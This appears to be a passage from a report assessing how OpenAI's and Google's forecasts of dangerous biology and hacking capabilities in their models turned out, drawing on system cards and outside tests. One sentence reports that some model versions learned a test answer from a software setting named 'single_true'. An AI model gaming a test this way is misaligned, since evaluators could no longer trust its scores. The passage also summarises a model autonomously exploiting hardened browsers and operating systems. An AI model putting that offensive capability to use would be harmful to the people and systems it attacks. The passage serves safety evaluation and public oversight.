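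Whether this amounts to High depends on who counts as a novice and how many novices must succeed. In June, OpenAI had described novices as people with "basic relevant training", which could include some of the students the experts had in mind. The newsletter ailabwatch had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. ChatGPT agent may well have reached High if a few persistent people are enough, but the experts' comments suggest that it fell short if the typical novice has to succeed.

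### The study with novices

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent with novices before releasing it. After a trial run with experienced testers who had no background in biosafety, it had a vendor bring in contractors trained in technical fields other than biology. OpenAI asked them to spend at least a day getting used to the agent. Each then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines but no AI model and the other with the agent. The quizzes were about producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin, and each had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

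| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and did not find one. The published margins of error imply a benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation on the abrin quiz and none on the anthrax quiz. The groups were too small to rule out that the agent gave people moderate help with abrin.

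This is the only one of OpenAI's tests in which novices took part, and they gained little. It is unclear how much this counts against the forecast, because the participants used a prerelease version of the product and OpenAI ran the study to test its safeguards. If the agent refused to answer or gave only general advice, scores would stay low however capable the underlying model was. Anthropic's participants, by contrast, used a model without safeguards and had much more time, and their scores roughly doubled.

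An hour is also short, since by OpenAI's own analysis an attacker would have to use the model persistently for weeks or months to cause serious harm. The study therefore gives some reassurance about the released product, but it can't show whether the model itself had reached High. OpenAI could have learned more by giving a third group the version without safety training, but that version might have helped people with no biosecurity background make a weapon. OpenAI wrote in June that it was investing in a safer alternative, in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills.

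### GPT-5 was still "on the cusp"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. This time OpenAI added, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that the model "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability". It applied the safeguards mainly to prepare for later updates that might make the model more capable.

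OpenAI had described deep research in February and o3 in April as "on the cusp", and it later described the models before ChatGPT agent the same way. The table compares the four releases on the tests that OpenAI repeated. Some cells give only a range or a ranking because OpenAI gave no exact figure for those results.

| | Deep research (February) | o3 (April) | ChatGPT agent (July) | GPT-5 (August) |
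|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed protocols (expert median 42%) | 28% | 43%, later corrected to below 42% | Highest so far, but below 42% | Below ChatGPT agent |
| Practical know-how (expert consensus 80%) | 72% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Below o3 |
| Virology troubleshooting (human average 40%) | 62% | Above 40% | No higher than earlier models | Above experts on a harder version |
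| OpenAI's decision | Medium | Below High | Treated as High | Treated as High |

SecureBio also tested GPT-5 and found it about as capable as o3. On the group's virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on a test about human pathogens (53.7% to 58.3%) and slightly higher on the hardest biology questions (47.6% to 44.1%). Both models did far better than human experts, who scored 22.6% on the virology test and 30.8% on the pathogen test.

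OpenAI put o3 below High in April but treated a model with similar biology scores as High in August. The change came more from the company's greater willingness to act without proof than from differences between the models. By August, OpenAI had also built the safeguards, so treating a borderline model as High took less extra work than it would have in the spring.

In February and June, OpenAI predicted what models would be able to do, writing that they would cross the threshold or reach High levels of capability. In July and August, it announced how it would treat two models. Those announcements would be enough to score a forecast like Anthropic's, which concerned only required safeguards. But OpenAI had predicted the capability itself, and by its own account in August, it had not yet shown that any of its models had it.

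Still, calling the forecasts wrong would be too harsh. OpenAI set no deadline, and under its framework, reaching High means in practice that the safeguards apply, which happened within five months. On that looser reading, the February forecast came true with ChatGPT agent after 142 days, and the June one after 29. Heidecke's version arguably took 50 days, until gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI listed that model as o3's successor and described ChatGPT agent as part of the same family as o3.

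Later results make it more likely that OpenAI forecast the direction correctly but the date somewhat too early. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on the same three subjects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, 65.9% on human pathogens and 61.6% on the most difficult biology questions, each 12 to 16 points above GPT-5's score. These figures leave out questions that Astra refused to answer, but refusals had been rare when SecureBio gave GPT-5 these tests, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

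Astra also did well on a test that OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5, in which models troubleshoot unpublished protocols from scientists' own laboratories. It scored 48%, or 63% excluding the questions it refused. The 80th-percentile score among a group of scientists with PhDs was 36%. If GPT-5 was close to the threshold in August 2025, a model this much stronger has probably crossed it, at least as measured by written tests.

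### Critical capability in biology

The next threshold, Critical, covers models that could help experts develop new threats or engineer a threat without people. In 2025, OpenAI described this level as some way off. Biosecurity experts from Signature Science worked through 31 scenarios with deep research and found that it connected distant pieces of biological knowledge better than the earlier model o1. But it could not produce an idea that was both new and technically feasible, and the experts rated none of the scenarios High or Critical. The firm's experts reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT agent, which could summarize published work on new threats but added little to existing resources. Heidecke told Axios in June 2025 that AI was "not yet in the world" of creating completely unknown biological threats. OpenAI's forecast that month covered only the High threshold.

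By September 2026, OpenAI was testing for Critical with data from laboratory experiments. For Astra, it kept one earlier test and added three new ones, all based on unpublished results so that a model couldn't look up the answers. In each test, the model had to predict the outcome of an experiment. The experiments were not very dangerous, but OpenAI believes that a model that predicts their outcomes well might also help someone design a pathogen.

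| What the model had to predict | Provisional threshold for concern | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered versions of a gene-therapy virus would assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How mutations would change the activity of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

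Each row uses a different scale, and higher scores are better in all three. In the fourth test, models predicted which mutations would appear in the DNA of bacteria-infecting viruses and their hosts as they evolved over 30 days. Lower scores are better on this test, and Astra's best was 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40.

Astra missed all four thresholds. It clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, only at predicting how mutations affect the human protein. Nothing in these results suggests that a Critical finding in biology is close. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that the model was the company's first to reach Critical in hacking. The overview gives no level for biology.

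The thresholds are rough guesses. OpenAI set the three for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called the task difficult and expects to revise the figures. It also retired two earlier tests for Critical after finding problems with them. In one, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. The answer was always one, and some versions of the model learned this from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". In the other, OpenAI had scored Astra's DNA designs with a second AI model instead of a laboratory experiment, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy the second model's mistakes.

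SecureBio's results were less reassuring. Astra was the first model it had tested that could design workable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. A version of Astra without biology safeguards was also asked to rebuild AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. It reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Skills like these matter more for new threats than for known ones. OpenAI's four prediction tests do not measure these skills directly, so a model could come closer to Critical without its scores on those tests rising much.

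OpenAI may also change its definition of Critical before any model reaches that threshold. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

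## How did OpenAI's forecasts about hacking turn out?

In November 2025, OpenAI forecast that its models would soon reach its High threshold for hacking. It released the first model that it treated as High 79 days later, on February 5, 2026, and by July it was saying that its newest models had reached that level. OpenAI seems not to have made a similar forecast for the next threshold, Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had already built and was testing. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

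### What a model has to do

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the work of finding and using flaws that matter to real attackers. OpenAI fears that such a model would make existing kinds of attack much more common.

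Critical covers attacks without precedent. A model reaches it if it can develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone. (An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw.)

To decide how to test for the High threshold, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. According to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), each attack had required skill at finding advanced exploits, the ability to carry out an operation from start to finish, and enough consistency to spread the damage or avoid detection.

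OpenAI used three tests for these skills. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to recover a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or cracking a code. OpenAI chose challenges that call for professional skill and measured how many the model could solve at least once in 12 attempts. The second, a public test called CVE-Bench, contains real flaws in web applications. OpenAI scored single attempts on this test to measure consistency. In the third, the cyber range, the model had to complete an operation with many steps inside a simulated network.

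OpenAI wrote that excelling at all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Even perfect scores could not prove that a model had reached High, because capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders.

### The forecast of November 2025

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialized in programming, did much better on these tests than its predecessors. It passed six of the eight cyber-range scenarios for which OpenAI reported a result, while GPT-5 had failed all four of the scenarios reported for it. But the newer model made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench, and its capture-the-flag score fell short of the level OpenAI had set as a sign of possible High capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model was below High and recommended harder tests and faster work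 on safeguards.

In the same card, dated November 18, OpenAI wrote that it expected "models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". As in its first biology forecast, it did not specify a model or a date.

Outside testing gave less reason to expect that OpenAI's models would soon reach the threshold. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so. The new model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, compared with 17, 11 and 1 for GPT-5. Irregular concluded that the new model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

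The two sets of results probably differ because of compaction, a feature that lets the model continue a task after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows and credited compaction with much of the improvement. Irregular had access to the feature but too little time to experiment with it extensively. The progress behind OpenAI's forecast may therefore have come mainly from the model's ability to keep working on a task, and much less from new knowledge of hacking, though either would help an attacker.

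### From 27% to 76%

On December 10, 2025, OpenAI reported in the post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory" and was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" the High threshold.

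OpenAI wrote only that each new model *could* be High, which is a planning assumption. The headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) made this sound like a prediction. Axios also noted that OpenAI did not give a date for the first High model or say what type of model it might be.

The post also described High differently from the framework. A High model could either break into well-defended systems remotely through previously unknown flaws, or give real help with sophisticated, hard-to-detect intrusions into companies and industrial sites. The first ability goes beyond what the framework requires for High and comes close to Critical. The second is easier to reach than the framework's version, because a model can assist an attacker without automating the attack. Whether the forecast came true could therefore depend on which description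 is used. OpenAI returned to the framework's wording in later system cards.

The next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 18, 2025) reported that the model had the best capture-the-flag results so far but lacked the consistency that OpenAI required. OpenAI repeated its November forecast word for word. It later described a February release as its first model in the High category, so it had not treated GPT-5.2, the general model behind GPT-5.2-Codex, as High either.

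These ratings did not contradict the December post, which only described a plan. The post's claim about the trajectory was easier to check, and it held up. By July 2026, OpenAI had replaced most of the old challenges because its models solved nearly all of them. It picked 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3-Codex, its February model, had rarely solved, and its best July model scored 96.7% on them.

### OpenAI treats a model as High

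Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the last notice in a post on X on January 23, 2026. He wrote that new releases for Codex, OpenAI's programming product, would begin the following week and that "we are going to reach the Cybersecurity High level" soon, according to VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement*. OpenAI had probably nearly finished the model by then, so the post was closer to an announcement than a forecast.

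GPT-5.3-Codex came out on February 5. The table shows how long before that date each statement appeared.

| Date | Statement | Days before February 5 |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | OpenAI expects models to cross High "in the near future" | 79 |
| December 10, 2025 | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High | 57 |
| December 18, 2025 | OpenAI repeats the November forecast | 49 |
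| January 23, 2026 | Altman writes that OpenAI will reach High soon | 13 |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) called the model's release "the first launch we are treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain". OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had done the same for biology with ChatGPT agent the summer before.

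Altman was less careful in a post on X, quoted by Fortune (2026), where he presented the precaution as a finding by calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who relied on the post would conclude that the capability forecast had come true that day, but the evidence in the card would confirm only a forecast about safeguards.

In December, OpenAI said that inconsistency kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High. Seven weeks later, it could no longer rule out that a new model was High. The new model may have been more consistent, or OpenAI may have become more willing to act when unsure, as it had in biology, or both.

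### By July, OpenAI considers High reached

OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High too. In July 2026 it released the GPT-5.6 family, which consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) begins with the usual wording that the company is "treating" all three as High, but it is more definite later. It says that Terra and Luna "do reach our High threshold" even though they are weaker than Sol, and that OpenAI's tests gave important evidence of High capability in Sol. All three models exceeded the score for High on the new capture-the-flag challenges.

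By OpenAI's own account, the capability it forecast in November had arrived by July 9, 2026, at most 233 days after the forecast. That forecast turned out better than the one for biology, where OpenAI was still calling GPT-5 "on the cusp" after the company had begun applying the safeguards.

Outside testing gave partial support. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access to the network and someone directed it to attack. This falls short of automating operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

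The case is stronger for the other way to reach High, which involves finding and exploiting useful flaws. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges involving current software and hardware. Sol solved only 19, but in doing so found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used products.

OpenAI also considered what currently keeps attackers from causing three disasters, including a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks, and listed limits such as skill, money and equipment. It wrote that the recent gains "do not necessarily collapse the bottlenecks" involved, yet its framework defines High as removing bottlenecks. The two statements are compatible if GPT-5.6 makes ordinary attacks easier to scale up while the worst ones remain difficult. Still, an outsider reading the same card could doubt that the models were fully High.

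### Did OpenAI forecast a Critical model?

OpenAI seems to have published no forecast that a model would soon be Critical in hacking. The best place for one would have been the GPT-5.6 card, which came out 29 days before the announcement about Astra. In that card, OpenAI ruled out Critical for Sol but did not say it expected a later model to cross the threshold. It had made that kind of forecast for High in November.

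OpenAI based the rule-out on a test called VulnLMP, in which Sol spent days at a time searching for flaws in widely used software with strong defenses, including browsers. Sol found promising flaws and got further with one of them than GPT-5.5 had. But it could not turn any of them into a complete, working exploit of critical severity against software in its standard configuration. OpenAI attributed this mainly to Sol's poor judgment about which leads deserved more work.

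These results could be read as a warning, but OpenAI did not say which model might reach which level. It wrote that much of the work of finding flaws was becoming easier to automate, and that defenders' head start "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve". Irregular rated Sol only equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, which suggested slower progress. The card also mentioned preparations for "potential future Critical capabilities", but those were for biology, where Astra later reached none of OpenAI's four test thresholds for Critical.

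The December 2025 post came closer to describing what Astra would do, because it mentioned zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. But OpenAI labeled that ability High, so the post gave readers no reason to expect a Critical model.

OpenAI's August 7 announcement is further evidence that it had made no public forecast. OpenAI cited its June 2025 post about biology to show that its framework had guided it through earlier transitions. If it had also published an earlier warning about Critical hacking abilities, it would probably have mentioned it.

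The public therefore got its first notice from tests of the model itself, which OpenAI had run "over the past few days." OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before it published. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had first described Astra less than a week earlier, on the previous Sunday, in a post about ten long-standing mathematics problems that it had solved.

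OpenAI may have made private forecasts, because its rules for models forecast to reach Critical depend on someone inside the company making such forecasts. It was probably also training Astra when it published the GPT-5.6 card, since Astra was solving hard mathematics problems by early August. But it told the public nothing specific until it had test results.

OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. That expectation turned out to be wrong. OpenAI was still planning the update on August 18, 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence about Astra as "preliminary". Two weeks later, the company judged Astra by the April 2025 definition of Critical.

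### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that the model "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Twenty-five days earlier, the company had said only that it "cannot rule out" this. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after delaying parts of its development to strengthen the safeguards.

It relied on automated tests and on longer assessments by experts. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the tests in OpenAI's system card. Irregular ran the last two tests.

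| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: break through 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses internally | 1 | 10 |
| SRE-Bench: work out how programs function without seeing their source code (share solved within four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber: find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench: complete long attacks (10 challenges, solved at least once) | 6 | 9 |

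Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must develop exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. OpenAI warned that this result might be inflated, because Astra's training data may have described the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded with a different one that it remembered.

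OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol and used far less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. On ExploitGym, a larger collection of 869 known flaws, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

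Tests that use known security flaws can't establish that a model is Critical, though they can show that it is improving, because the definition requires the model to find unknown flaws by itself. The expert assessments were closer to the definition. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well defended. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

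Astra broke through the browser's defenses after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its work to the official version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in at most 12 hours. In July, Sol had failed to produce a comparable result against any of the software in the VulnLMP test. The difference in outcome is large, although the two models did not face identical conditions because OpenAI has since retired that test.

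Irregular's results fit the finding less well. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber set. Astra did solve 86 of the challenges, and it found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. One flaw let a person without an account read and change data in a widely used database system.

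OpenAI gave no explanation for the difference. Its own experts may have given Astra more time and computing power, or the two groups may have had different ideas of what counts as fully hardened. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI withheld the names of the products while their makers fixed the flaws. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the most important evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff.

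It is also debatable whether Astra can break into "many" critical systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI described two expert-led successes, and Irregular's findings add several other kinds of product. The framework sets no minimum number and allows for "holistic judgment" in such cases. The evidence clearly shows that Astra could attack some well-defended software without human guidance. OpenAI had to infer that this ability extends to many such systems, but the variety of flaws Astra found makes the inference reasonable.

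### Why the two verdicts differ

OpenAI first said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, and later said the same about Astra and Critical. It assumed GPT-5.3-Codex was High and released it with the safeguards for that level. It held Astra back and kept testing, then presented evidence that the model was Critical.

The stakes partly explain this. OpenAI had been preparing the safeguards for High since at least November, whereas a Critical finding could force it to halt a model's development. A mistaken Critical finding could therefore have stopped development unnecessarily, but it could have been dangerous to rule out Critical by mistake.

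Critical is also easier to test than High, even though it is the higher threshold. OpenAI can install real software on its own computers, ask a model to break in and see whether it succeeds, without harming anyone. It has no equivalent in biology, where a direct test would mean making a weapon. Whether a model has reached High depends on what is holding attackers back, which a developer cannot observe in a laboratory. In November 2025, OpenAI's tests could rule out High but not confirm it. By September 2026, OpenAI had watched Astra do much of what the definition of Critical describes.

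## What did Google and other developers forecast?

In spring 2025, Google warned that its models might reach its critical capability level (CCL) for hacking within a few months. It later tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found all three below that level. In August 2025, Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons, but by November it had concluded that the model had not. It is unclear whether xAI, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon has published a comparable forecast.

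### A forecast from every round of tests

Google's forecasts result from its testing procedure, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decided case by case whether to publish a forecast. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, in force from February to September 2025, crossing the alert threshold meant that a model might reach the CCL before the next round of tests.

Google explained in the May 9 version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it sets alert thresholds "significantly below the actual CCLs" (critical capability levels). When a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the CCL. When a model passes the alert threshold, Google drops that assumption, tests more often and speeds up its work on safeguards.

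Each round of tests therefore produces either a reassurance or a warning. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, describes a study of whether the model could manipulate people. Some of the 610 participants discussed a topic with a chatbot, and others read flashcards with common arguments. The chatbot changed people's beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards did on most measures, but no more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. In effect, Google forecast that its models would not reach the manipulation CCL before the next tests.

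A reassurance is a stronger claim than a warning because a single model that reached the CCL too early would disprove it. No single result can disprove a warning that a later model may reach the CCL, so outsiders can judge the warnings only by how often a CCL finding follows.

The approach depends on capabilities improving fairly smoothly. If a model jumped from below the alert threshold to above the CCL, the alert would come too late. Google tries to guard against this by running extra tests on any model that looks like an exceptional advance.

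The table shows the main results for 2025, including those from the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

| Model | Area | Main evidence | Google's wording | CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring) | Hacking | 4 of 12 hard challenges solved | CCL possible "in the next few months" | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Hacking | 4 of 12 | Alert threshold "continues to be met" | No |
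| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | CBRN | Experts saw substantial uplift in parts of an attack | "Further study is required" | Not ruled out in August; ruled out by November |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Hacking | 11 of 12, but 0 of 13 new challenges | Alert threshold "continues to be met" | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November) | CBRN | Mostly saved users time | Alert threshold "has not been reached" | No |

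### The hacking warning of spring 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics said broke the company's public commitments (Fortune, 2025). The first version of the model card, dated April 16, said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Google published its warning about later models between April 16 and May 9, after people had been using 2.5 Pro for weeks. The warning was still useful because it concerned later models, but Google could have published it sooner.

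In the card's summary, Google wrote that models might reach the hacking CCL "in the foreseeable future". In the detailed section, it called it "possible that subsequent revisions in the next few months could lead to" such a model. The second version is more useful because it gives a rough deadline, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had done in its forecasts. But Google said only that this was possible and gave no probability, so the forecast could hardly be proved wrong.

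A model would reach the CCL by making high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper than they were with the AI tools of 2024. Google can't measure this directly, so it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and had experts estimate what each step cost. It then used about 50 hacking challenges to test the skills involved, such as gathering information about a target, building tools and staying hidden. Twelve of the challenges are hard, meaning they require an experienced professional.

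Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert by solving four hard challenges. Google did not publish the score that triggers the alert, or an estimate of how much a model with that score would reduce the cost of an attack. Outsiders therefore could not tell how close the model was to a tenfold reduction.

### From 4 hard challenges to 11

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved no more of the hard challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google had made a few of them more difficult in the meantime. Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11. It used unintended shortcuts on two of them, but Google's experts concluded that it could probably have solved both in the intended way.

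In May, Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCL because it struggled with most of the hard challenges, "which are representative of real-world scenarios". By that reasoning, a model that solved nearly all of them should have been close to the CCL or past it. In November, Google relied instead on 13 new challenges that simulate a whole attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them.

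Google had good reasons to change the test. Each old challenge covers one task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, but an attacker has to combine many such tasks. Google had also commissioned the new set before the results came in, because it expected the old one to become too easy for models.

But the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The CCL is about helping attackers, who can do some of the work themselves. A model that handled four stages of a five-stage attack would score zero on that challenge and could still save an attacker a lot of money. Google had written in May that even partial automation could reduce the resources an attack needs. To show convincingly that the model had not reached the CCL, Google would have to show how far it got in each challenge and how much human effort remained.

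Outside testers gave Google's conclusion some support. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain well-defined tasks but had more trouble with hard ones. Google did not name these testers, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that named testers could have confirmed the basic facts when the model came out.

The definition of the CCL had also changed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates version 3 of the framework to September 22, 2025, when the warning was still open. Under that version, a model reaches the hacking CCL if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". The new definition is closer to what people care about, but it no longer includes a number. Google was applying it in November when it found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL, so the model may or may not have achieved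 the tenfold cost reduction that the spring warning was about.

Google may have moved the alert threshold too. In one passage of the November report, it wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "continues" to meet the threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. In another, it wrote that solving almost all the hard challenges brought Gemini 3 Pro over the threshold, which suggests that earlier models had been below it. A higher threshold under the new framework would explain both statements, but so would loose wording.

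Because Gemini 3 Pro had set off the alert, Google did extra hacking tests on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reported that the new model, like Gemini 3 Pro, set off the alert but did not give attackers enough help to meet the CCL.

### Did the hacking warning come true?

In the version of its forecast with a deadline, Google thought it possible that a model would reach the CCL within a few months. About half a year later, it found that its new leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not, even though that model was a generation newer than the "revisions" of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had in mind. The version about the "foreseeable future" has no end date and was still unresolved when Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

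After the first alert, Google tested at least four models, including the updated Gemini 2.5 Pro it released in May 2025, and found each one below the CCL. The alert was not necessarily a mistake, because Google deliberately set the alert threshold low, and a threshold that gives enough notice will often be passed long before the danger arrives. More frequent tests and earlier work on safeguards are a small burden in return for that notice.

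However, the alert became less informative the longer it stayed on. Google gave the same verdict to a model that solved 4 hard challenges and one that solved 11, although the second was much better at hacking. Google could fix this by setting a second alert closer to the CCL, or by publishing a probability that the next model will reach it.

OpenAI began treating its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, but Google's results don't show that its own models were worse at hacking. OpenAI's threshold is based on whether a model removes bottlenecks for attackers, and Google's on whether it adds severe harm, so the same model could pass one and not the other. OpenAI also acted as a precaution, whereas Google concluded from its tests that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL.

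### The CBRN alert and its reversal

Gemini 2.5 Pro had stayed below the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google wrote in the May card that this result gave it confidence that models developed before the next regular tests were "unlikely to reach CCLs" in that area. On August 1, 84 days later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, and said it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL.

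At the time, a model reached this CCL if it gave significant help to someone with few resources, resulting in "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Google based its assessment mainly on the judgment of 15 experts, eight from inside the company. They worked through complete attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but they estimated that the model was substantially more useful than searching the web for some parts of the process.

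Other evidence was more reassuring. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice tests, but its written answers did not consistently get users past all the most difficult steps. Outside testers, who had not finished their work, found that it sometimes made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Such mistakes matter because the CCL concerned people who would probably lack that expertise.

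Google released Deep Think with extra safeguards against CBRN misuse while it continued to study whether the model needed them. This decision was more a judgment about an existing model than a forecast. OpenAI had made much the same decision about ChatGPT agent 15 days earlier.

Google's method also nearly failed in this episode. An alert is supposed to go off at least one round of tests before a model reaches the CCL, but the first model to set it off might already have reached the CCL, so there was no advance warning. Google caught the problem because it ran a full set of tests on Deep Think, which it considered exceptionally different from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model had turned out to be above the CCL, Google's reassurance in May would have been wrong within three months.

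In November, Google reported that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met", so the May reassurance was correct. This reversal is unusual. Anthropic reserved the right to move Claude Opus 4 back to weaker protections, but kept the stronger ones on its top models.

Google's statement about the reversal doesn't make clear whether the company judged Deep Think by the old definition or the new one. Under version 3 of the framework, the CBRN CCL covers people with low to medium resources, not just low resources, which makes the level easier to reach. But the model's help must now add expected harm "at severe scale" in specific scenarios, which may make the level harder to reach. Google described the new approach as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

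Under this approach, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, which Deep Think had reached earlier. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology tests, notably one about planning DNA cloning, and about as well on troubleshooting virology experiments. The change of framework probably explains at least part of the different result, so the lack of an alert does not show that the danger had receded.

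Google also had better evidence in November than in August. Panoplia Laboratories was running a randomized trial in which novices did physical laboratory work related to a biological threat, some with access to AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others with only the internet. The trial was much more relevant than a written test because it covered hands-on laboratory skills. Google took the preliminary results into account but gave no figures, and the trial used an older model.

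Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time by summarizing public information. Outside testers reported that people with technical training might work faster with it, while people with less training got little benefit and were sometimes worse off. If that is right, the model was far from enabling a novice to cause serious harm. Google still kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

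### Gemini 4 Argon

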